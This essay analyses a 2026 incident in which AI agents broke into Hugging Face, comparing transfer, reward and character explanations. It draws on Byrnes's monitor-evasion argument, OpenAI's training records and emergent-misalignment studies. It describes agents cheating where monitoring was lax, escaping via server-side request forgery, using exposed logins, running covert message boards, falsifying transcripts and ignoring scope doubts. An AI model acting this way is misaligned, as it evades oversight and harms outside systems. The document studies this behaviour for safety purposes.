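One reason restraint might spread less well is that developers can punish only the misconduct they detect. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how future AI with brain-like learning might go wrong, made this argument in 2025. An agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, because both occur on the same occasions. It also can't learn from penalties without sometimes breaking a rule, and no monitor detects every violation. So training favours "follow the rules" less consistently than "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and Byrnes expects agents to learn the second.

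An invented case shows how the incentive works. An agent can do each task honestly, for an average score of 0.3, or cheat, which scores +1 if undetected and −1 if caught. A strict monitor catches 90% of cheating on half the tasks, and a lax one catches 10% on the other half.

- Cheating under the strict monitor earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 on average.
- Cheating under the lax monitor earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8.
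- Honesty everywhere earns 0.3, and cheating everywhere earns 0.
- Cheating only under the lax monitor earns (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55.

If the agent can tell the two kinds of task apart, training pushes it towards the last policy. Meanwhile, the developer sees cheating disappear wherever the monitoring is good.

Byrnes compares the resulting agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escape attempts. If a riot leaves the front gate open and a bus waiting outside, those punishments won't keep him in his cell, because they taught him which attempts fail and he still wants to leave.

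One objection is that "follow the rules" is the simpler lesson, so a model might learn it first and keep it. Byrnes replies that RL systems readily learn exceptions when those exceptions are rewarded. For example, a system that plays Pac-Man can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

The stronger objection is that monitoring only has to be good enough that an agent can't gain by cheating systematically. In the invented case, cheating scores less than honest work once the lax monitor catches more than 35% of it. But that threshold depends on how much honest work can score. On a task with no solution, where honest work scores 0, the monitor has to catch more than half of the cheating.

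Byrnes himself applied the claim to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from RL rather than pretraining, and he did not think that was true of the models of 2025.

A developer can create the same problem without penalties. Cotra described how developers may be tempted to delete the training runs in which a monitor detects cheating and continue with the rest. If the monitor misses some cheating, those runs stay in with their high scores, so only undetected cheating affects the weights. She would rather the developer fix the tasks, and perhaps return the model to a point before the problem began.

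The July attack offers limited support for Byrnes's argument. The agents worked hard to hide from a scorer how they had obtained their flags, which is the sort of behaviour he expects. But METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. An agent with a general habit of evading anyone who might object should have thought about people more often. The transcripts fit better with Cotra's account, in which the agents worked out what could keep them from a passing score and planned around it.

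### Whether the view explains too much

The objection that a loosely described strategy explains nothing applies to the whole transfer view, because a "general strategy" can explain any outcome once it is known. If an agent attacks a company, supporters of the view can say that its persistence transferred, if it refuses, that its caution did, and if it gives up halfway, that both did. Because the explanation would fit every possible result, a developer can't use it to decide which training tasks to change.

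The reply is to commit to predictions before looking at the behaviour. The mechanism suggests several that could turn out false:

- **Amount.** The comparison suggested for the budget agent should hold for workarounds in general: a model rewarded for them should use more of them in unseen settings than an equally trained copy that was not.
- **Overlap.** Measure the inner products before training. Misconduct should increase most where they are largest and hardly at all where they are near zero.
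- **Usefulness.** An agent that has learned to probe for missing information should open private files when it needs something from them, and rarely otherwise. If it also begins to insult users or lie for no benefit, a change of character would explain that better than a strategy.
- **Partial repair.** Penalties in one setting should reduce misconduct in related settings that the developer never touched, but by less, as they did in setting C.
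- **Ordinary conditions.** Some of the misconduct should survive when tasks are solvable, runs are short and no other agents are present. If it vanishes, the conditions mattered more than the habits.

The test of usefulness is especially valuable because it distinguishes the transfer view from a rival view that also relies on training, if the researcher defines the strategy narrowly beforehand.

Predictions of this general kind are difficult but possible. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given set of examples will noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception or flattery. They scored forecasters by the chance that they assign a higher probability to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that were shown sample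 training examples and asked for a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that had an AI model investigate the data in detail, then combined its ratings with simple statistics, scored 0.80 on models and data it had not seen.

The low scores are a reason for caution about explanations that seem obvious afterwards, since capable forecasters who saw examples from the same data did little better than chance beforehand. The higher score shows that training data can help predict later misconduct, but the successful system relied almost entirely on one rating, which measured how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind at its strongest. How well the data matched the particular fault added little. This pattern fits a general change of character better than the transfer of a specific strategy.

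Chen and colleagues trained their models to imitate sets of about 1,000 written examples and measured the faults with multiple-choice questions. They did not test reinforcement learning, where a forecaster would have to read an agent's runs and scores instead of a fixed set of examples. Only OpenAI has the runs and scores for the July agents.

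## The comparison with a person's first crime

The comparison with a person's first crime is an argument that an AI agent might commit break-ins or theft even if a developer searched all of its training runs and found no reward for either.

Suppose a bookkeeper who had never stolen anything moved money out of a client's account to pay a debt. Nobody had ever rewarded her for theft, but her salary had rewarded her skill with accounts for years, and she had got out of earlier difficulties by quietly finding her own solution. She also wanted the money for ordinary reasons. The theft was a new kind of act for her, but it drew on abilities, motives and a strategy that had worked before, as with the agent that opened a colleague's private folder. Just as her clean record didn't show that she couldn't steal, an agent's clean training record doesn't show that it can't misbehave.

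Real embezzlers can fit this pattern. For *Other People's Money* (1953), the criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed prisoners who had taken positions of trust in good faith and later abused them. He concluded that they had a money problem they felt unable to share, realized they could secretly use their position to solve it, and found a way to describe the theft that they could live with, such as "borrowing". The theft largely required skills they already used at work.

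### Possibility, frequency and cause

The comparison refutes the general rule that a learner does only the kinds of things it has been rewarded for, since one exception is enough. Strictly, a human exception refutes the rule only for humans, but Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent is an exception among machines, because it followed its guide and visited the spheres in an order that training had never rewarded. The bookkeeper's case therefore adds little to the proof and is mainly useful for showing how ordinary abilities can combine into a serious offence.

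The comparison doesn't show how often such misbehaviour happens. Cressey interviewed people who had stolen, so his study doesn't show how many bookkeepers with the same debts and access stay honest. The rate could be low for AI models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports only limited generalisation, to tasks similar to those in training, in models trained with RL on tasks they could cheat on.

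The comparison also doesn't show what caused any particular case. After the July attack, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* (2026), also compared models with people but reasoned in the opposite direction, taking the attack as highly revealing about what OpenAI's training had rewarded. Its author, a former sociology student, likened the way a model is shaped to the way people grow up, first by imitating others, then through upbringing, and finally under laws and the threat of prison.

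If misconduct can occur without earlier reward, an offence doesn't prove that training rewarded it, though it may still make that likely. Suppose training rewarded break-ins in 100 models and didn't in another 100. If 20 of the first group and one of the second later break into something, then 20 of the 21 offenders, or 95%, had been rewarded for it. If ten of the second group offend, the figure falls to 20 out of 30, or 67%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how common offences are without earlier reward, which the comparison with a person's first crime doesn't establish.

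### What criminologists say about first offences

The bookkeeper seems to have worked out her theft alone, but the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland argued that people learn crime by communicating with others, mostly in close groups. In his theory of differential association, which reached its final form in 1947, they learn both techniques and "definitions", his term for attitudes that make breaking a law seem acceptable or unacceptable. According to the theory, a person turns to crime when the definitions favourable to breaking the law outweigh the unfavourable ones.

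An AI agent could learn from others through the human text it was trained on or through messages from other agents. Learning from messages fits the view that unusual conditions explain the misconduct. On the July message board, agents posted working methods and could see that others were using them, so the board supplied both techniques and attitudes. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that agents often pressured one another to accept risks. She also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of the agents in the attack appeared to have arrived recently, found it under way and joined. The technology site Gizmodo likened them to people swept up in a mob, who excuse what they do because everyone around them is doing it.

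This fits the agents that joined later much better than the agent that started the board, which had no other agent to learn from when it made its first folder. Critics had long raised a similar problem with Sutherland's theory. If people learn crime from criminals, it is hard to say where the first criminal learned it.

Ronald Akers added reward and punishment to differential association theory, in a revision he began with Robert Burgess in 1966. In his social learning theory, imitation matters most when someone first tries an offence, and whether the person continues then depends largely on the consequences. This later stage resembles the view that training had already rewarded the agents' misconduct. OpenAI's account of its agents' messages to each other also has two stages, but it traces the first messages to habits from authorised teamwork, whereas Akers would have looked for someone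 the agents had imitated.

Experiments by the psychologist Albert Bandura are good evidence that people can learn an act without being rewarded for it. In a study published in 1965, nursery-school children watched a film in which an adult attacked an inflatable doll in unusual ways. Some saw another adult reward the attacker, some saw the attacker punished, and some saw neither. When left with the doll, the children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks. The experimenters then offered all the children treats for each attack they could reproduce, and the difference disappeared, because the children who had held back had learned the acts just as well.

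Bandura's distinction between learning an act and performing it is useful for thinking about language models. A model could learn from text how burglars work and not act on it until it expects some benefit, and RL could give it the habit of pursuing that benefit. Imitation and reward would then each explain part of the same offence. The experiment doesn't cover invention, though, because the children had watched the acts they copied. The bookkeeper may never have seen anyone rob a client.

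Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi thought that people don't need to be taught to commit crimes. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), they argued that most offences are easy and offer quick benefits that would tempt anyone. But people differ in self-control, which children develop when their parents watch them, recognise misbehaviour and correct it. Crime follows when a person with little self-control has the opportunity. Gottfredson and Hirschi also expected such people to lack self-control in other ways, for example by driving recklessly or drinking too much.

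Self-control theory treats low self-control as a stable, general trait, which resembles the view that training changes an agent's character. It also emphasizes opportunity, which resembles the view that conditions matter most. The July agents had plenty of opportunity, including working logins that someone had left exposed. But the theory describes people with low self-control as impulsive and quick to give up. The agents spent days on careful projects with uncertain benefits, so they combined weak restraint about rules with a great deal of patience.

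White-collar crime is a better match, and Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory has had trouble explaining it too, because it often requires a career that impulsive people struggle to build. *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, describes an earlier case in which an AI agent under pressure engaged in insider trading. It had looked for good trades and failed, and an employee had warned it of a market downturn. Another employee then gave it a tip and made clear that management wouldn't approve of using it. A commentator quoted in the post called the result "a very human form of AI misalignment". The case is closer to Cressey's explanation than to a theory of impulsive offenders, since the agent had a problem, a secret way to solve it and the skills of its job.

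Criminologists can accept more than one of these theories. Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen combined the results of earlier studies in 2000 and found that low self-control predicted crime, but that what people learned from others still mattered. None of these theories requires a reward for crime before the first crime. They support the claim that unrewarded misconduct is possible, but they also offer explanations for it other than the transfer of strategies learned through reward.

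### Where agents differ from people

People want food and security whatever their upbringing, but a newly pretrained language model has no hunger or debts. If an agent breaks into a company's systems to get a passing score, training probably produced its motive as well as its skill. That would make training more responsible for an agent's first offence than upbringing is for a person's, though an agent could still misbehave in ways its training never rewarded.

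The trained motive may also be very strong. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, compared an agent given an impossible task to a prisoner facing execution who will try anything. Cotra similarly compared the agents to people trying to survive or protect their families. Both were trying to explain why the agents did so much for a test score that seems trivial to an outsider. Neither comparison measures the motive's strength, and a few July agents declined to join the attack.

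Someone considering a crime usually knows they could lose their job, friends or freedom. Most agents have little to lose beyond the score of the current run. The July agents worked hard to avoid the one penalty they expected, a failing mark, so they could respond to consequences. Fear of punishment holds back many people who have a motive and an opportunity, so the comparison probably makes agents look safer than they are in this respect.

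Cotra says people in Washington sometimes suggest to her that developers should simply punish agents more, which she considers very dangerous. She thinks penalties for failing at impossible tasks helped produce the desperation behind the attack. The threat of prison can also deter someone who has never been there, whereas a penalty in training changes the agent's habits and, as Byrnes argued, may teach it only which attempts fail.

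People also have more practice at admitting failure. An employee with an impossible assignment can tell the boss, and most have learned that this is better than fraud. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes a model in training that has run out of legitimate ways to solve a coding problem. It could report that it is stuck, but the training task has no user to tell and no reward for telling one. Training can therefore reinforce only continued attempts at the task, including cheating. An agent trained mostly on such tasks would be more likely than a person to misbehave rather than admit failure.

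This may help explain why none of the July agents alerted a human, even though, as Cotra pointed out, they had internet access by then and could have sent an email. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing these agents with agents rewarded for reporting failure.

The comparison is less clear because a language model has been trained on far more accounts of crime than any bookkeeper has read, including confessions, court reports and technical descriptions of break-ins. These accounts make unrewarded misconduct easier, because the model has less to invent. But they also weaken the case that transfer caused the misconduct, since the agent may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

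In addition, many first offenders have already profited from wrongdoing. The bookkeeper may have padded her expenses for years before she took a client's money, and a first conviction is only the first offence that a court has recorded. Similarly, an agent's first attack on an outside company could follow many smaller violations that earned reward, such as copying a stored answer. If so, the comparison supports the view that training had rewarded the misconduct. It can support the argument for transfer only if it starts from the first unauthorised act, however small.

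The greatest difference is that copies of one model may all act the same way. If each of 1,000 bookkeepers independently has a 1% chance of stealing, about ten will steal, and there is almost no chance that half of them will. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of one model are in the same situation, and their shared disposition determines whether they steal. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that this disposition is dishonest, the expected number of thefts is again ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of the copies steals and a 1% chance that all of them do.

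Real agents fall between these cases, because what each one writes is partly random and their circumstances differ. Cotra argued that if 1,200 copies of one person sat in separate rooms facing the same threat, what one copy did would reveal a great deal about the rest. The July agents could also read each other's messages, which made them even less independent. So the 700 attackers are much weaker evidence about how easily misconduct arises than 700 unrelated people would be. A human crime rate is also a poor guide to the danger, because a rare disposition in a model can produce many offenders at once.

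### The first offence in May

The July attack was not comparable to a person's first crime. Each agent could look like a first-time offender because it began its run with no memory of earlier runs. But its weights carried the effects of whatever training had rewarded, and OpenAI's own account includes rewarded break-outs and unauthorised messages. An agent can therefore have a repeat offender's habits without remembering any offence, whereas a person's habits and history belong to the same individual.

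The nearest thing to a first offence is the earliest known unauthorised note, which an agent left for others during training in May 2026. OpenAI's explanation is that agents carried over a habit from authorised teamwork. This closely matches the story of the bookkeeper, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the explanation. If the note followed smaller violations that had already scored well, it wasn't a first offence either, and only OpenAI's stored runs could show whether it did.

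## The view that the misconduct had been rewarded in training

OpenAI has described some of those stored runs, and they suggest a simpler explanation of the July attack than transfer. Well before July, agents in training had copied hidden answers, taken over machines they were only meant to use, and left each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI says training reinforced this kind of behaviour. On this view, the July agents repeated what had worked before, but had more time and more agents working together.

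*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, puts the view most bluntly, arguing that the agents recognised their own hacks as cheating and that rewarding those hacks led to more of them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also describes the attack as an extended form of reward hacking. Before either of OpenAI's August reports appeared, Willison suspected in *My comment on Now we have a timeline* (2026) that the training of a new model was the key to what went wrong, though he added that he knew little about how such training works in practice.

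### The record of May and June

The earliest known trace is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory, the shared package service, on April 20. OpenAI does not say what the file was for.

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using material behind several Google Drive links. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI had not intended it to be. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the material. This technique, called server-side request forgery, tricks a server into sending requests that the attacker can't send directly. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory.

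On May 12, in another training run, an agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and that it could leave a note, though it thought this was unlikely to work. The note read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

The next day, a second agent in the same experiment needed the same missing file. This one had internet access. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using a login that someone had left exposed. This happened during training, two months before the attack.

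Other agents began to find the notes on May 13 and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credentials for installing packages. By May 26, agents had successfully used request forgery and reached the internet, partly thanks to information on the board. That day, agents in what OpenAI calls an unrelated research workload found six exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to create a repository. They also set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service to send further requests, and asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack, though the two closely resemble each other.

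Agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory on June 26 during an evaluation, so no score reinforced the behavior. The method may still have reached agents in training, since training and evaluation runs both used Artifactory, but OpenAI reports no such case.

This history shows what agents did, but OpenAI gives no scores for any of these runs. The May 8 agent probably scored badly, since its attempt failed. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI does not say which model that agent ran on, so that model may not have been the one behind the July attack. OpenAI says that the internal model was in training while the board and the improvised internet access existed, which gave it many chances to earn reward by using them.

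### Two break-ins that scored well

The best evidence about reward comes from two other training runs. In one, an agent copied a reference program, and in the other, an agent took administrator rights to set the time on a post. Both agents received a positive reward.

In the first run, the agent could send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs with its own, and it found a flaw in this testing interface. According to OpenAI, it asked itself whether there could be "a grading integrity issue" and whether copying the program was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Many of the July agents similarly noted that Hugging Face was out of scope and carried on. If OpenAI's method rewards every step of a successful attempt, as Group Relative Policy Optimization does, the reward strengthened both the copying and the decision to ignore the doubt.

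The second run shows why tasks with no proper solution are especially likely to teach cheating. The agent had no legitimate way to set the time, so most attempts at such a task would fail. Suppose that *n* agents attempt a task and only one passes, with a score of 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 1/*n* and the standard deviation is √(*n* − 1)/*n*. The advantage of the passing attempt is therefore

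(1 − 1/*n*) / (√(*n* − 1)/*n*) = √(*n* − 1)

If only one of 16 attempts passes, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing attempt on an ordinary task that half the attempts pass. Training therefore reinforces an agent that breaks in where every other attempt fails almost four times as strongly as one that passes the ordinary task. OpenAI has not said which method it uses, but methods that compare attempts at the same task generally reinforce rare successes more strongly.

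OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it says that at the scale of its training, unstable systems and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

### What OpenAI measured

Two runs don't show how common such behaviour was. After the attack, OpenAI adjusted automated monitors to catch the behaviours it now knew about from July, then used them to recheck the chains of thought, actions and final answers from millions of earlier runs.

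Cheating of all kinds rose over the training runs that contributed to the internal model. Most of it was simple, such as finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a piece of code. Out-of-bounds probing also rose during one of those runs. This included searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of the tools provided. Agents probed most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing.

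By contrast, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run that OpenAI examined, while the serious form, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If reward had simply taught agents to communicate more, the overall rate should have risen too, which suggests that training changed what they communicated. This would make sense if a note that an agent left for itself rarely affected its score, while an answer from another agent could turn a failure into a pass. OpenAI plotted the serious form on an enlarged scale, so it was probably still a small part of the total.

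OpenAI's text gives no figures for any of these rates. The probing chart covers only part of one training run, and the communication chart covers a single run. More importantly, the charts show how often agents probed or communicated, but not how those attempts scored. To establish that reward caused the increase, OpenAI would need to show that attempts with probing scored better than other attempts at the same tasks.

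The increases could have other causes. A model that becomes more capable during training will get further with the same tricks, and the tasks may have changed. Later agents also had more messages to find and answer as the board grew, so serious communication could have risen even if the model's habits had stayed the same. OpenAI says only that reinforcement of the probing "may have contributed" to what the internal model did in July.

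The events of July help assess the last of these alternatives, because OpenAI had erased the board on July 6. According to METR, the first agents in its collection started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and some agents were exchanging messages again by 17:00 the next day. The old messages were gone, so the natural explanation is that the habit of exchanging messages had survived in the model's weights. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* also attributes the quick return of the board to training. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a few needed to think of using the board.

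The agents treated the board as a discovery, and its founder wrote that using folder names to communicate was "interesting". This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because agents don't remember earlier runs and so can be surprised by something that training has made them good at finding.

### Transfer first, then reward

OpenAI makes two claims about how the unauthorised messages arose, and the evidence for each is different. First, it believes that agents learned that working together helps when they were trained with an authorised collaboration tool, and then looked for other ways to do so when the tool was switched off. The tool, which OpenAI uses to train some models, lets an agent start a few helpers, divide a task among them and exchange information. Second, OpenAI claims that training reinforced the improvised messages once they appeared.

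Some details of OpenAI's own account fit the first claim poorly. Agents often began by writing notes in shared systems to remember things or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they weren't alone and started to collaborate. In such cases the first note was not meant as communication, so training in teamwork might explain the second agent's response but not the note itself.

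The request of May 12 fits this view better, because the agent addressed it to others. But an agent could also have inferred from general knowledge that other agents existed and that one might have the file. A good test would be whether models trained without the collaboration tool leave such messages less often. OpenAI found improvised channels in the training of "some" of its models, so it may have the data to check this, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

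The claim about reinforcement is plausible, since an agent that receives a missing file can finish its task. But OpenAI does not report the score that followed any particular message. Its evidence is better for break-ins, because it describes two that were rewarded.

If both claims are right, transfer produced the first messages and reward made the useful ones common. Suppose one in 10,000 agents with a blocked task asks others for help because of its training in teamwork, so that ten out of 100,000 ask. If a few of them get what they need and pass, training makes asking more likely, and the rate might eventually reach one in 100. The next 100,000 agents would then make 1,000 requests. Nearly all of those would be partly due to reward for earlier requests, but training could not have rewarded asking if the first ten agents had not done it.

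This sequence makes the July agents a poor test of whether agents misbehave without earlier reward, because training had probably already rewarded them for several parts of the misconduct. They might have built the board anyway, as the first agents did in May, but their behaviour can't show that they would have.

### Sorting the July behaviours

The table below sorts the main behaviours of the July agents by what OpenAI has disclosed about training. "Directly rewarded" means OpenAI says training rewarded or reinforced that kind of behaviour. "Close" means training contained something similar, but with an important difference or no reported score.

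| July behaviour | Nearest known case in training | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Persisting for days | OpenAI trained the internal model to be highly persistent | Directly rewarded |
| Probing shared systems | The agent that took administrator rights to set a post's time; probing rose during training | Directly rewarded |
| Reaching the internet through Artifactory | Agents learned to do this during training; OpenAI says such cases earned reward | Directly rewarded |
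| Building a message board | Improvised channels, which OpenAI says training reinforced | Directly rewarded |
| Working out the flags from public information | Copying the reference program; looking up answers | Close |
| Taking assignments from agents with other tasks | Dividing one task through the authorised tool | Close |
| Using outsiders' exposed logins | The Hugging Face login used on May 13, with no reported score | Close |
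| Breaking into outside companies' systems | None reported | No known precedent |
| Falsifying the record of their own actions | None reported | No known precedent |
| Risking their own task to help others | None reported | No known precedent |

Seven of the ten behaviours have a precedent, which strongly supports the view that little in July was new. However, the three without one include some of the most serious.

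Whether the outside break-ins count as rewarded behavior is debatable. Agents had earned reward for break-ins during training, but as far as OpenAI has disclosed, those break-ins took place within the systems set up for the task. If the model treated every machine it could reach alike, the attack on Hugging Face was close to something that had been rewarded. But the July agents seem to have noticed the difference, since they often wrote in their chains of thought that Hugging Face was outside their task.

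The closest case to falsifying a transcript is the agent that changed the time on a post, but its instructions had asked for that time. Training may still have influenced how the July agents deceived. They tried to falsify their actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR suggests that, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. METR says they could also have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge.

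The agents that risked their own tasks could have learned to do so from a score shared between agents, but OpenAI's account says only that collaboration was beneficial in training.

The claim of "no known precedent" also depends on what OpenAI looked for and chose to publish. It has not said that it searched the training runs for falsified transcripts or attacks on outside companies and found none.

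### A new plan made of rewarded steps

Defenders of the transfer view can reply, with Cotra, that no training run contained the attack as a whole.

Defenders of this view reply that a plan made of rewarded steps isn't new in the relevant sense. If a gang pays a man on separate nights to pick a lock, switch off an alarm and open a safe, and he later does all three in one night, the burglary as a whole is new to him, but the gang can't say that it never paid him for that sort of thing.

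This argument works only if the rewarded steps were themselves misconduct. Training has rewarded every agent for typing commands and reading files, so any plan can be divided into rewarded steps if the steps are small enough. Honest security work consists of the same commands. Several parts of the July plan meet the condition, including the unauthorised messages and the escape to the internet. The attack on an outside company and the falsified transcripts don't, unless a developer counts them as the same kind of act as the rewarded break-ins.

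Rewards for the individual steps also don't explain why the agents combined them as they did. The same habits could have led them to submit their computed flags on the first day, which would have been enough to pass. They built a much larger scheme because they believed there was a stricter scorer and could plan around it. A person with a full list of the rewarded cheating in June could reasonably have predicted more stolen answers and more message boards, but it would have been much harder to predict that the agents would break into Hugging Face to study an imaginary scorer.

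The rejoinder is convincing about who is responsible and how to fix the problem, because a developer that stopped rewarding the steps would probably have made the plan less likely. It is less useful for predicting what agents will do with the habits they already have.

### Training the same model without the rewarded cheating

A developer could learn much more by training the model again without rewarding the cheating. It would train two copies from the same starting point and for the same amount of training, one on the original tasks and the other on repaired tasks where cheating couldn't score. Each agent working on the repaired tasks would also have its own package service, so that agents couldn't leave messages for one another. The developer would then test both copies on ExploitGym with an empty Artifactory.

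The developer would have to repeat the test with many separate groups of agents, because agents that share a board don't act independently. Suppose the original copy builds a board and attacks an outside system in 18 of 20 groups. If the repaired copy does so in only one of 20, rewarded cheating was necessary for most of the misconduct. If it does so in 15, most of the misconduct didn't depend on rewarded cheating and must have come from either transfer from acceptable habits or the conditions of the test. Training a third copy on the repaired tasks without the collaboration tool would test OpenAI's claim about where the messages came from.

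The repair might also make the second copy less capable, since probing a system is a useful skill in ordinary debugging. A less capable copy would attack less often regardless of its habits, so the developer would first have to check that both copies did equally well on tasks that can be solved honestly.

The July data allow an accidental comparison between the internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the same test. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for traces of the main board, 122 came from Sol. But the published reports don't give the number of Sol agents OpenAI launched, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. The Sol agents could also join a board that the internal model's agents had started.

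Saved versions of the internal model from early and late in its training would make a better comparison. If the late version built message boards more often than the early one in identical, empty environments, the growth of the old board could not explain the difference. OpenAI moved the saved versions it had into restricted storage, so the experiment may still be possible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. This experiment would require that access.

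## The view that training changes the agent's character

On the character view, rewarding a model for cheating changes the kind of agent it acts as, whereas on the transfer view it teaches the model a useful method. Human writing describes many people who cheat, and many of them also lie and cover up what they did. A model rewarded for faking test results might come to act as such a person would, and then give a customer reckless medical advice even though it gains nothing by doing so. Retraining the same model without the rewarded cheating would show whether the reward mattered, but not what it had taught.

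### Characters learned from human text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and habits of style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona. Knowing who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so training a model to predict human text should teach it many personas.

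Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the one users talk to. If so, rewarding the Assistant for cheating changes which character it is. They are unsure how complete this account is.

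Some evidence suggests that the characters exist before the model receives any reward. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to four traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these patterns were present after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished chat model still changed its behaviour.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how one kind of act could change others. Suppose a model writes as an honest engineer with probability 99% and as a cheat with probability 1%. The engineer fakes a test 1% of the time and the cheat 50% of the time. The engineer lies to users 1% of the time and the cheat 40% of the time. If each faked test is treated as evidence about who is writing, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the cheat by 50% / 1% = 50. The odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99 after one faked test and to 2,500:99 after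 two.

| Faked tests | Probability that the writer is the cheat | Rate of lying to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 34% | 14% |
| 2 | 96% | 39% |

In a calculation using Bayes' rule, lying rises from 1.4% to 39% even though no lie was rewarded. Real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule, and it takes many more steps than the calculation. But any weights that make a cheating character more likely also make faked tests more likely, so rewarding faked tests strengthens those weights.

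The size of the effect depends on how unlikely an honest writer would be to do the act. If the instructions had allowed faking tests, the engineer might also have done so half the time. In that case, the odds would not have changed, and lying would have stayed at 1.4%. So the character view predicts that rewarding an act should affect other behavior less when an honest agent could have done the same thing. The transfer view doesn't obviously predict this.

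### Insecure code and an imitation of Hitler

Betley and colleagues (2025) came across emergent misalignment by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that each contained a security hole the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

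Two comparison sets help explain why. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it openly and for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second comparison is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code either way, but the code implied something different about its author.

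In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case of what they called "weird generalisation". They wrote 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each question asked for the answer in the same distinctive format. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this set and asked for its name in that format, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions in the same format. It behaved normally without the format.

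None of the 90 examples, which included details such as a liking for Wagner, showed a harmful act that the model could have generalized. Its harmful behavior must therefore have come from what it already knew about the man they described. This shows that a model can infer a character from scattered facts and then act like that character. But the researchers chose facts that fit one man, and the model learned by imitation. Rewarding a model for passing tests points much less clearly to any particular character.

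### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside OpenAI's models for such characters. They first showed the effect isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it misaligned in general, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

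Wang and colleagues then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning instead of examples. A grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suggest that training draws on something the model already contains. The misaligned model's chains of thought sometimes named a character, such as a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model had referred to its role as ChatGPT.

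To find these characters, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

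The most powerful of the ten features, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity alone separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. Several of the other features correspond to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

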